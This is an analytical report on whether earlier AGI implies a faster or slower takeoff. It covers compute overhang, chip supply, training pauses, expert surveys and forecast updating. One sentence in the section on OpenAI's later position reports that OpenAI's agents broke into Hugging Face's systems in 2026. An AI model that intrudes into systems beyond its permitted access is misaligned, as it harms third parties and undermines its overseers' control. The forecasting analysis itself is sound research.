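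How fast the transition goes after the first human-level AI depends on how much hardware that AI can use, because more hardware allows a faster AI, a more powerful one or more copies. If hardware was the bottleneck, researchers will build the first one as soon as they can barely afford it, perhaps on the largest supercomputer of the day. They will have few spare machines for more copies, so the intelligence explosion will at first go only as fast as hardware grows. If software was the bottleneck, hardware will have improved for years past the level one AI needs, so developers can run many copies almost immediately and the change can be sudden. Sandberg concluded that it is "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity", where the singularity is the upheaval that an intelligence explosion would bring.

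Two dates are enough to restate the argument. Let H be the year in which a leading project can first afford the hardware for one human-level AI, and K the year in which researchers know how to build one. AGI arrives in whichever year is later. If affordable hardware doubles every two years, then on arrival the project can run

copies = 2^((arrival year − H) / 2)

Some invented dates show what follows:

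| Hardware affordable (H) | Know-how available (K) | AGI arrives | Copies on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 2030 | 2032 | 1 |
| 2032 | 2042 | 2042 | 32 |
| 2030 | 2036 | 2036 | 8 |
| 2042 | 2036 | 2042 | 1 |

A forecaster who knows H but not K is choosing between the first two rows. The later arrival has 32 times as many copies, so takeoff should be shorter, which is the early-slow pattern of the 2010 argument. A forecaster who knows K but not H is choosing between the last two rows, where the later arrival has the fewest copies and the pattern is early-fast. The last row is a late but smooth singularity, which is a coherent scenario. Sandberg could set it aside because he expected hardware to improve on schedule under Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. Anyone who takes seriously the forecasts of a compute slowdown after 2028 has less reason to assume this.

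The argument also treats hardware and know-how as separate requirements, so that no quantity of chips can replace a missing idea. Models built on effective compute treat them as substitutes. In those models, a developer with poor algorithms can still reach AGI by using more chips, so a large stock of chips can't build up unused while everyone waits for an insight. This difference explains much of the disagreement between Sandberg and Davidson. The record since 2010 favours substitution, since larger training runs account for much of the progress in AI. But the last step to AGI may still need an idea that nobody has had.

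### Three kinds of spare capacity

People who argue about overhang often mean different things by it. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that the most common definition among friends its writer asked was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post rejects this definition as useless, because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. A joint forecast should separate spare chips to run copies of an AI, room to train a larger one, and room for better algorithms on the same chips.

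The 2010 argument and the definition in *Hardware overhang*, an entry by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, both concern running copies of an AI. If plenty of hardware is available when the software is ready, there will probably be many powerful AIs as soon as there is one. If the software comes first, the first powerful AI will be expensive, and such AIs will stay rare for a while. This kind of overhang is larger when AGI is late because of software, which gives the early-slow pattern.

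Even a developer short of hardware could run more copies than the argument suggests, because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. A commenter on Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) guessed that GPT-4 was trained on about 10,000 chips and could run on about 8, so the training chips could run about 1,250 copies. The commenter added that a model three times as large takes nine times as much computing to train but only three times as much to run. If training runs take equally long, the chips from the larger run can run three times as many copies. So an AGI that takes more computing to train, and probably arrives later for that reason, comes with more copies even when hardware was the bottleneck throughout. This adds to the early-slow pattern, but it is unclear by how much, since an AI that has to think for a long time about each problem needs more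 chips per copy.

Spare chips can also bring the arrival date forward. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that if nobody can train AGI by about 2035, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI of the time. Developers could use those chips to get more out of systems that fall short of AGI, for example by letting a model reason step by step before answering, or by generating many answers and keeping the best. AI research might then become fully automated much sooner. Davidson thinks this alone could easily shorten timelines by about five years if training AGI takes 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and by more if the requirement is higher.

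This estimate complicates the 2010 argument. It moves late arrival dates earlier by more years than early ones, which narrows the range of plausible dates. The systems that come just before AGI also use the spare chips, so fewer are idle when AGI arrives. Part of the sudden jump that would have followed a late arrival is therefore replaced by faster progress before it.

Room to enlarge training runs has the opposite effect. *Taboo “compute overhang”* describes this room as the best candidate for a standard definition, and Stein-Perlman measures it in orders of magnitude of training compute. Davidson's figures for the share of the world's chips in one training run suggest that this room shrinks over time, so an early AGI can be followed soon afterwards by a much larger one, which is the early-fast pattern. A late insight could have a similar effect. If a new algorithm suddenly made AGI possible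 with a hundredth of the compute that the largest existing runs use, developers could immediately train something far bigger.

An overhang can also be room for better algorithms, which requires no spare chips and which a software intelligence explosion would exploit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists network designs, training methods and data among the things that AI could improve. One commenter on the *Taboo* post proposes measuring this overhang as the gap between the first AGI and the best AI that anyone could train with the same computing power. How the gap depends on when AGI comes isn't quite obvious, though the commenter thinks it is obviously smaller if AGI comes soon. A late AGI may have used an enormous amount of computing power wastefully, which would leave a lot to gain. But it would also follow more years of human research,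 which may already have found the easier improvements.

| Spare capacity | When it is larger | Pattern it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to run more copies | Late arrival, if software caused the delay | Early-slow |
| Room to enlarge training runs | Early arrival, before runs use most available chips | Early-fast |
| Better algorithms on the same chips | Depends on how much research came first | Either |

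### Altman's claim

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for short timelines in a 2023 OpenAI statement. He wrote that a short timeline was more likely to bring a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang", and also seemed to make coordination easier. He did not say which kind of overhang he meant.

Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to state the strongest case for this view, though they did not fully accept it and had no contact with OpenAI's leaders. They argue that overhang may be low now compared with later, because a new chip technology or a sudden inflow of money could cause the supply of computing to jump. A moratorium on large training runs would also create an overhang directly. They also argue that the companies at the frontier in 2023 could agree to go slowly more easily than a larger and more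 varied group could later, because there were only a handful of them, all Western and most openly concerned about AI risk. Hadshar and Lintz concede that later companies might be just as cautious if awareness of AI risk grew dramatically, and that their point about overhang might not hold if competition intensified.

They conclude that a leading company might slow takeoff by moving faster now, because using up the available computing power early leaves less room for a jump later. They admit this is a bit counterintuitive. Losing a year before takeoff could be worthwhile if it made takeoff last long enough, because safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems during that period.

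Critics made two replies. One was that companies in 2023 were spending far less than they could. If AGI had arrived then, its developers could have raised their spending on training many times over, so a very short timeline meant a large overhang of the second kind. Altman's claim fits the other two kinds better, since an early AGI would be expensive to run and less hardware would have accumulated before it.

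The other reply, made when Altman sought trillions of dollars for new chip factories, was that if a large stock of chips makes takeoff dangerous, building more makes it more dangerous. Suppose, using the two dates above, that know-how arrives in 2036 and affordable hardware in 2042. If new factories bring affordable hardware forward to 2038, AGI also arrives in 2038, and the project can still run only one copy. If they bring it forward to 2030, AGI has to wait for know-how until 2036, and by then the project can run eight copies. More chips therefore shorten the timeline only while affordable hardware would arrive later than know-how, and after that they only enlarge the overhang.

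A reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can influence the arrival date more easily than the speed. Whether hurrying AI along would slow the takeoff depends, like the rest of this dispute, on whether spare hardware is building up.

### Are chips going unused?

According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of two essential inputs in 2025, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. They used only about 12% of advanced logic chips, the processors themselves. The supply of processors alone would have allowed AI to expand about eightfold by taking over production from phones and computers, but memory and packaging would have run out almost at once. AI's true shares were somewhat higher,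 because Epoch's estimates leave out other designers, such as Huawei and Meta, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes.

The room for AI to take a larger share of processor production then shrank fast too. In 2026, all the main AI chips were moving to the 3-nanometre process run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If AI took the rest as well, its supply would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in 2026, but less than 1.2 in 2027. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 12%, which covers older processes too and leaves out the networking chips and ordinary processors in AI data centres, but AI's share was clearly rising. Chiam and colleagues also found that rental prices were rising even for chips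 almost two generations old, and that every specialist cloud provider they asked had already committed its clusters.

The shortage continued into the autumn. Zheng (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and other processors, made up 68% of TSMC's third-quarter revenue, and smartphones 21%. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said that demand was still far ahead of supply and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

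An AGI that arrived in 2027 would therefore have few idle chips to use outside the AI industry, but it might have many chips to use inside it. A developer could stop serving customers and switch those chips to the new system, though only once. If a company uses half of its computing for research and 45% for customers, moving the customers' share to research would multiply research computing by 1.9. The figures also don't show how much of the AI industry's own stock a single training run could use, so they don't rule out the second kind of overhang. But gathering more chips in one place takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion data centre and about two years for a major upgrade of a chip factory.

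The evidence supports the first half of the 2010 argument, about early arrivals. Hardware is scarce, and the first AGI would use much of what its developer has. The evidence doesn't test the second half, because we can't tell from today's shortage whether chips would be plentiful in 2040. An early AGI could still take off quickly by improving its algorithms, because scarce chips limit only two of the three kinds of overhang.

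### Learning that AI is late and making it late

Learning that AGI won't arrive before 2040 gives a forecaster evidence about the cause of the delay. Chip production may have stalled, in which case there is little overhang, or the software may have proved difficult, in which case there may be a lot. The forecaster should revise takeoff duration according to how likely each explanation is. The covariance in a joint forecast summarises these revisions.

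If a government forces AGI to wait until 2040, the covariance between arrival date and takeoff speed can't be used to predict the result, because the government has chosen the cause of the delay. If it bans large training runs while chip makers carry on, hardware accumulates, which could make takeoff faster. If it limits chip production instead, takeoff may be slower. If all work stopped everywhere for ten years, including at chip factories, AGI would come ten years later and takeoff would take as long as before. Someone can therefore consistently forecast that earlier AGI would mean a faster takeoff, because they think any natural delay would come from slow growth in computing, and still expect a ban on training to make takeoff faster.

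Stein-Perlman says a ban on large training runs would cause a later jump only if the ban ended suddenly or someone evaded it, and AI could then catch up with where it would have been. If AI couldn't catch up at all, progress would resume at its old rate, and a two-year pause would leave AI permanently two years behind. If it could catch up fully, developers would jump straight back to the old trend. Stein-Perlman expects something in between, and suggests asking how good a model as large as GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. The weaker that model would have been, the more progress depends on things other than chips.

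AI progress is unlikely to catch up fully after a pause because each advance helps produce the next. Developers learn from each training run how to do one ten times larger. New models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce useful data and help with research. A pause interrupts all of this, even if chip production continues.

### What happened to other technologies

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases where something external, such as a war or a law, had halted a technology while its most important input kept improving, and where progress then jumped back to the old trend. He went through several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of sudden progress, and found no good example.

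The land speed record comes closest to an overhang. It hardly rose between 1939 and 1963, at first because the Second World War turned industry to other purposes. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After these became widely available to private buyers, a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid progress followed. The record did not quite return to its earlier trend before stalling again. Few people were trying to break it, and Heninger suspects that in a more important field someone would have used a jet engine sooner.

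Other cases resemble an overhang only on a graph. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then caught up with its trend because one generation of cable needed three simultaneous improvements, when most had needed only one. Particle accelerators also went through slow and fast periods as new designs replaced old ones. Industrial methods in general improved while the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, yet Americans drank less after the ban than before it. That doesn't suggest alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though Heninger could not find good price data to check.

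This is useful evidence against treating a jump as the default, but AI may be an unusual case. Few technologies improve so directly when developers buy more of one input. Developers have repeatedly made better AI by using more chips, while using a thousand times as much glass wouldn't make a better optical cable. For this reason, Stein-Perlman had doubted that good historical parallels existed. A good parallel would need an input like training compute that grew steadily until an outside event interrupted its use. Heninger still considers an overhang plausible, though less likely than progress that resumes at a similar or slower rate.

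One of his explanations for the lack of examples is that temporary bans tend to become permanent or give way to stricter rules than before. For example, biologists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the moratorium a year later. If a ban on AI training ended the same way, the first of Stein-Perlman's conditions would not be met, and the accumulated chips would matter much less.

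### Would chip makers keep building?

Heninger's other explanation is that a pause reduces demand for the input. Fast cars account for almost none of the market for jet engines, so demand for engines barely changed when record attempts stopped. But AI companies buy a large part of the world's advanced chips, so a pause in AI would reduce demand for them. The forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* extends the point to everything else that AI progress needs, since companies would invest less in chip design, factories, research and data centres during a pause, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the missing work would have to be done in sequence afterwards, so developers could not use up the overhang in a few months.

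A commenter on that post offered a calculation for a three-year pause. Three new generations of graphics chips, each four times as good as the last, would give a factor of 64. Better algorithms would give another 64, and companies doubling their spending every year would give 8. The first training run after the pause would then effectively be about 32,000 times as large as the last one before it. The post's author replied that this ignores the argument, since it assumes every input would grow as if the pause changed no one's plans. The commenter argued more convincingly that chips would still have buyers during a ban on training new models, since video games had paid for graphics processors long before AI did and people would go on using existing AI models.

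By 2026 the point about video games mostly no longer held. If an industry that takes 60% or more of the newest chips stopped buying, the factories would be affected. TSMC's investment now follows AI demand closely. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026* (2026) reports that the company was doubling the pace at which it expands advanced production. In October TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan because of strong customer demand, as Zhang (2026) reported in *台积电法说会*, and said it had about 25 building projects under way worldwide.

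However, the effect of those projects on the overhang depends on their timing. TSMC plans to start volume production at the additional factory in the first half of 2028, and would probably finish building it even if governments stopped large training runs in 2027. Much of the growth in chips that companies had already paid for would therefore still happen during a pause of a year or two, but a ten-year pause would outlast every existing order. Developers would also have a reason to keep buying chips if the pause let them sell access to their existing models, so the overhang should build up fastest in a short pause that covers only training.

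### Pauses while computing power grows

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much faster takeoff would be after such a pause for a company whose computing power doubles every six months whatever it does. Takeoff in the model runs from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, and lasts 18 months at full speed. At any given level of ability, research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power. The numbers are illustrative and follow a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

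If the company stops for a year just as it reaches the Automated Coder, its computing power quadruples in the meantime. Research then goes twice as fast at each level as it would have, and Gan's equations give a takeoff of about 11 months from the restart. After a two-year pause it lasts between six and seven months. The result depends on growth during the pause, as changing that one assumption shows:

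| Computing power during a one-year pause | Takeoff after the pause |
|---|---|
| Quadruples, as Gan assumes | 11 months |
| Doubles | 14 months |
| Stays the same | 18 months |

The one-year pause in the first row delays the end of takeoff by only about five months, because the company makes up the other seven. Whether the pause shortens takeoff depends on whether it comes before or after the Automated Coder, the milestone that marks the start. If the company pauses just before it, takeoff starts a year later and is seven months shorter. If the company pauses just after it, the start date doesn't change and takeoff, including the pause, is five months longer.

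The company doesn't have to use its extra computing power to speed up research. Gan shows that a company restarting after a year can repeat the original 18-month path exactly by giving research one eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research or for serving customers. An overhang makes a fast takeoff possible, but a rule about how companies divide their computing power could still prevent one.

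In this model, a pause can reduce risk even if takeoff is faster afterwards. With a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, an early one-year pause lowers the chance by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety, because the company then spends less time at the most dangerous levels of ability. A pause that begins more than about 13 months into takeoff raises the risk. Gan points out that these results assume the danger of each advance doesn't grow with its speed, although people who worry about overhang usually believe that it does.

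Gan's model leaves out the effect of a pause on chip investment, which is the reason Heninger expects the overhang argument to fail. The table's first row is therefore close to an upper limit for a one-year pause, unless chip supply was about to grow even faster.

Computing power that grows during a pause also makes the pause harder to maintain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that have agreed to stop, one of them six months behind. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years it would need less than six because it has far more computing power, even though its AI has not improved. The leading country then has less time to notice and respond, so the monitoring has to be better and more expensive. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost to both sides after about 19 months, or after about 32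 if monitoring is half as expensive. A forecaster who expects a long pause should therefore allow for it ending without warning, when an overhang matters most.

### OpenAI's later position

Altman's 2023 argument suggested that delay would only cause trouble later, but OpenAI has since moved towards accepting some delay. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself. In 2026 the company paused parts of its work on new models after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that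 it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

The proposal is only partly a reversal. In a 2023 statement that Hadshar and Lintz quote, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested limiting how much frontier AI could improve each year. A limit on ability also deals with overhang better than a simple pause. Chips may accumulate while one limit holds, but the next limit restricts how much developers can use them to improve their AI. Stein-Perlman recommends a gradually rising ceiling on training compute for a similar reason. The danger returns if the agreement collapses, because every participant would then have several years of unused computing power.

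In a joint forecast, such an agreement would break the usual link between when AGI arrives and why it arrives then. If AGI arrived in 2035 under a system of limits, the date would be weak evidence of how hard AGI was to build. The limits would determine how long the takeoff lasted, and it would be very short if they failed.

### Which input is scarce?

A forecaster can test for overhang by imagining that AI has just reached the start milestone and asking what would have made this happen sooner. If ten times as many chips would have, chips were scarce and few are idle. If more chips would have made no difference because developers were waiting for an idea, chips are probably plentiful. If developers had the chips and the ideas but not permission, whether there is an overhang depends on how much computing power has grown since the restriction began.

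Whether chips or ideas are the bottleneck can depend on the start date, so the forecaster should give probabilities for each date separately. Suppose takeoff lasts three years if chips were the bottleneck and one year if ideas were. For a start in 2028, with chips as scarce as they are now, the forecaster might give 80% to chips and 20% to ideas, so the expected duration is 2.6 years. For a start in 2040, the probabilities might be 40% and 60%, which gives 1.8 years. The earlier start has the slower expected takeoff in this example entirely because of hardware overhang.

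The link between arrival date and speed can also disappear easily. If growth in computing has slowed by 2040, a takeoff with scarce chips might last five years instead of three. The expected duration for 2040 then rises to 2.6 years, the same as for 2028, so the arrival date no longer affects the estimate of speed.

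## Checking against expert surveys and individual forecasters

Thousands of AI researchers have said when they expect human-level AI, and several hundred have said how fast they expect things to move afterwards. These answers can help a forecaster who is unsure how arrival date and takeoff speed are correlated, but only if the same people answered both questions and someone compares each person's two answers. A median date and a median speed are compatible with any correlation between the two.

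### Across people and within one forecast

Paired answers would show whether people who expect AGI sooner also expect a faster takeoff. The covariance in a joint forecast is something else, because it describes how one person would revise their estimate of speed on learning the date. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose Ema and Finn each give even odds to two scenarios:

| | Earlier scenario | Later scenario | Average |
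|---|---|---|---|
| Ema | AGI in 2028, takeoff of 3 years | AGI in 2032, takeoff of 5 years | 2030, 4 years |
| Finn | AGI in 2038, takeoff of 1 year | AGI in 2042, takeoff of 3 years | 2040, 2 years |

Ema and Finn both think that an earlier AGI would mean a shorter takeoff, and in each of their forecasts the covariance between arrival date and takeoff length is +2. But Ema expects AGI sooner than Finn does and a longer takeoff, so in a survey of the two, earlier AGI forecasts would go with longer takeoff forecasts. This could happen if they agree that faster growth in computing would bring AGI sooner and shorten the takeoff, but Ema thinks AGI is closer to today's systems and further from superintelligence than Finn does.

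Averaging Ema's and Finn's forecasts mixes the two relations. By the law of total covariance, the pooled forecast has a covariance of −3, the sum of the average covariance within each person's forecast (+2) and the covariance across the two people's averages (−5). Someone who adopted the pooled forecast would respond to news of an early AGI by expecting a longer takeoff, although neither Ema nor Finn would. In practice, people disagree enough for this to matter. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

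### The AI Impacts survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, and about 15% replied, or 2,778 people. The main question about arrival was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of 1,714 respondents was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

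Another 774 people gave dates for the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. The two milestones sound almost the same, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers are 69 years apart. They note that only the HLMI group was told to assume no major disruption to science, and that the other group first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon. The forum post *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* finds none of the possible explanations completely satisfactory, and suggests that most AI researchers have no clear and consistent predictions about the future of AI. Answers also depended on the question format. People asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people asked to give the probability for a given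 year put it 34 years away.

For speed, AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording and the number of answers:

| Question | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | 299 | About even chance (41–60%) |
| Will technology improve dramatically faster, for example tenfold, after HLMI? | 298 | 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 |
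| Will AI be vastly better than humans at all professions after HLMI? | 282 | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |

The last question is the closest match to takeoff from AGI to superintelligence. Someone who gave both of its median answers would expect takeoff to last between 2 and 30 years, with only a one in ten chance that it takes less than 2.

AI Impacts had asked nearly the same questions in 2022. Over the following year, the median HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but the medians on speed didn't change, according to a table in the preprint of the same paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). That would make sense if respondents had decided that AGI was closer but hadn't changed their minds about the growth of computing or the distance from AGI to superintelligence. In the small model, this is the case where only the distance to the start of takeoff changes.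 The evidence is weak, though, because mostly different people answered in the two years, and when people answer in round numbers, the median can easily stay the same despite small changes in opinion.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and announced the results as "coming soon" in the *FAQ* on its methods. But in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

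### A comparison nobody seems to have published

AI Impacts reports dates and speeds separately, and there appears to be no published comparison of the two for the same respondents. Anyone could make one, because the anonymised answers are public. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also announces open-source code for working with them. AI Impacts assigned most questions at random and independently of one another, and about 62% of respondents gave an HLMI date, so about 174 of the 282 people who answered the question on vastly better AI should have given one too. For each of the other two speed questions, the overlap should be about 184 people.

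The analysis would first estimate each person's median HLMI date from their three answers about timing. It would then rank people by that date, rank them again by the probability they gave to vastly better AI within two years, and correlate the ranks. Ranks are safer than dates because some people answered "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. People who answered in different date formats need to be ranked separately, because the 17-year difference between the formats would otherwise obscure much of the relation.

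An early-fast pattern would appear as a negative correlation, with earlier dates going with higher probabilities. With 174 people, a true correlation of −0.2 would be statistically significant about three times in four, and a much weaker one would probably go unnoticed. The data behind *2022 AI expert survey results* are also public and might add about 230 people, if AI Impacts assigned the questions independently that year too.

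This would show whether people who expect HLMI earlier tend to expect faster or slower progress after it. Each respondent gave only one probability of fast progress after HLMI, regardless of when it arrives, so the answers could not show how any one person's expected speed depends on the arrival date.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and others. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest AGI dates, from the wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as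 much as the human. This is a harder milestone than AGI as defined in this report.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. These medians assume agreement before 2100, though people often quote them as unconditional. The experts' overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). That is halfway between the conditional median and upper quartile, so their unconditional median is around 2057.

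Those dates may be too late. In the same wave, the median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Before the wave closed, METR published a figure of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel could also provide paired answers, because the same people return. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes questions from an earlier wave, in November and December 2025, about whether AI-driven research would lead to an explosion of capabilities. The institute has already matched 264 experts and superforecasters between its first and eighth waves to see how their views had changed. It could match the 2025 answers about acceleration with the 2026 answers about AGI in the same way.

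### Metaculus

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) covers almost exactly the interval from AGI to superintelligence, but it starts from a milder milestone than AGI as defined here. Around October 2025 the estimate was 32.6 months, from 332 forecasters. An earlier version, with 320 forecasters, had a median of 29.9 months, with a quarter of the probability below about 8 months and a quarter above 10 years.

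The estimated length of the transition also depends on the end milestone. When the estimate for the time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI in general was 32.6 months, the estimate for the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle" was 22.4 months.

On a separate question, Metaculus has put the arrival of weakly general AI in April 2028, based on about 1,700 forecasters. Adding 32.6 months gives superintelligence around the end of 2030, though, as with Lifland's figures, the sum of two medians need not be the median of the total. At least four fifths of the people behind the April 2028 date did not contribute to the 32.6-month estimate. The published summaries don't link each person's answers to the two questions, so they can't show whether the answers are correlated.

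### Forecasters who have given both numbers

Few individuals have published an arrival date and a time from there to superintelligence. Two who have are Davidson and Lifland, and the Metaculus figures can stand beside them:

| Forecast | Arrival milestone | Median date | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | April 2028 | 2.7 years |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Mid 2032 | About 2 years |
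| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do all cognitive tasks | 2043, from his simulations | Under a year |

In the table, each later date goes with a shorter takeoff, which fits the early-slow pattern. Most of that trend may come from the milestones, which get more demanding down the table. Davidson's and Lifland's models each show the early-fast pattern in their own simulations, so the table may be a real example of what happened with Ema and Finn.

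The pattern is also fragile. Even if dates and durations were unrelated, three forecasts would line up perfectly in one direction or the other a third of the time. Adding the *AI 2027* scenario, which has an early date and a one-year takeoff, breaks the pattern. Newer dates might break it too, since Davidson's are more than three years old and Lifland's group moved its own earlier in November 2026.

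Even a longer list of forecasters would be weaker evidence than its length suggests, because they read and review one another's work. Lifland's group, for example, built its model with Davidson's as a predecessor. People who expect advanced AI to arrive late are also less likely to publish a takeoff forecast, so a fair list would need several people like Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. The forecasters' record so far doesn't show whom to trust either. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

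### How a false correlation can arise

A question's wording can create a correlation between two answers if it affects both. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI date depends on when most panelists agree that AGI exists, which might be some years after it arrives. Someone who expects a long delay would report a later AGI date and fewer years from then until superintelligence, so disagreement about the delay creates the same false link between early AGI and a slow transition as disagreement about the definition of AGI. The institute has had trouble before with a question that depended on the panel's judgment. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post, pointed out that the institute had reported people's forecasts of what the panel would choose as if they were probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute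 later corrected its report.

Differences in wording do less harm when they are random. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to a format for the date questions, so the format can't depend on anyone's views on speed. The variation in format adds noise, which more often hides a real correlation than creates a false one.

General optimism about AI, meaning the expectation that AI will be capable whether or not that is good, is harder to deal with. Someone who gives high probabilities to every impressive-sounding achievement will report an early date and a high chance of fast progress without having thought about how the two are related. The AI Impacts question allows a partial check because it covers both 2 and 30 years. Suppose one person answers 10% and 60%, and another answers 15% and 90%. The second gives a higher two-year probability, but both put a sixth of their 30-year probability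 in the first two years. If people with early dates give higher probabilities than others but put the same share in the first two years, the correlation between early dates and fast progress probably reflects general optimism.

When forecasters share sources, a few opinions can look like many. If ten people take 2028 and a one-year takeoff from one model, and ten others take 2040 and a four-year takeoff from another, arrival date and takeoff length will be perfectly correlated across the twenty, even though their answers come from only two models. A survey can reduce this problem by asking people which forecasts they have read.

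Finally, people who skip questions can distort the result if their skipping depends on their views about both timing and speed. Suppose 100 respondents are split evenly among the four combinations of early or late and fast or slow, so there is no correlation. If ten of the late-and-slow people skip the takeoff question, 50% of the early group but 62.5% of the late group will expect a fast takeoff. This creates a false correlation of about 0.13 between early and slow. If only four skip it, the correlation is about 0.04. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, so skipping can't have distorted its results much. The 85% of invitees who didn't take the survey are a bigger worry, although the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

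### Asking for the relation itself

A survey could avoid much of this by asking each person how the speed of the transition depends on when AGI arrives. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a suitable design, which METR piloted with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical results. A survey on takeoff could use arrival dates as the hypothetical results, asking how likely superintelligence is within two years if AGI first exists in 2028, and how likely it is within two years if AGI first exists in 2040.

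Respondents would need the same definitions in both cases, and an instruction to assume that nobody had deliberately delayed AI. They should also give their reasons. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) collected the reasoning of 25 leading researchers through interviews, and interviewers could use the same method to find out whether someone's answer is based on spare hardware, on growth in computing or on no specific reason. A sceptic who answered 6% for 2028 and 3% for 2040 would have an early-fast forecast, and an enthusiast who answered 40% and 60% would have an early-slow one. In an ordinary survey of dates and speeds, their answers would probably have suggested the opposite.

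## Updating on new evidence about arrival, speed or both

Most AI news bears more on one part of a joint forecast of arrival and speed than on the other. A forecaster can sort a new observation by holding the arrival date fixed and asking whether the observation would be about as likely before a fast takeoff as before a slow one. If so, it is evidence about arrival only, and it should change the forecast of speed only as far as the two are correlated.

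### The update in numbers

Suppose two forecasters both give 45% to a fast takeoff, but one has an early-fast pattern and the other has an early-slow pattern. Both then see news that is three times as likely if AGI is early as if it is late, and equally likely whether takeoff is fast or slow. Each forecaster triples the two early entries and rescales all four probabilities to add up to 100%.

| | Early and fast | Early and slow | Late and fast | Late and slow | Fast in total |
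|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-fast pattern, before | 30% | 20% | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Early-fast pattern, after | 45% | 30% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 52.5% |
| Early-slow pattern, before | 20% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| Early-slow pattern, after | 30% | 45% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 42.5% |

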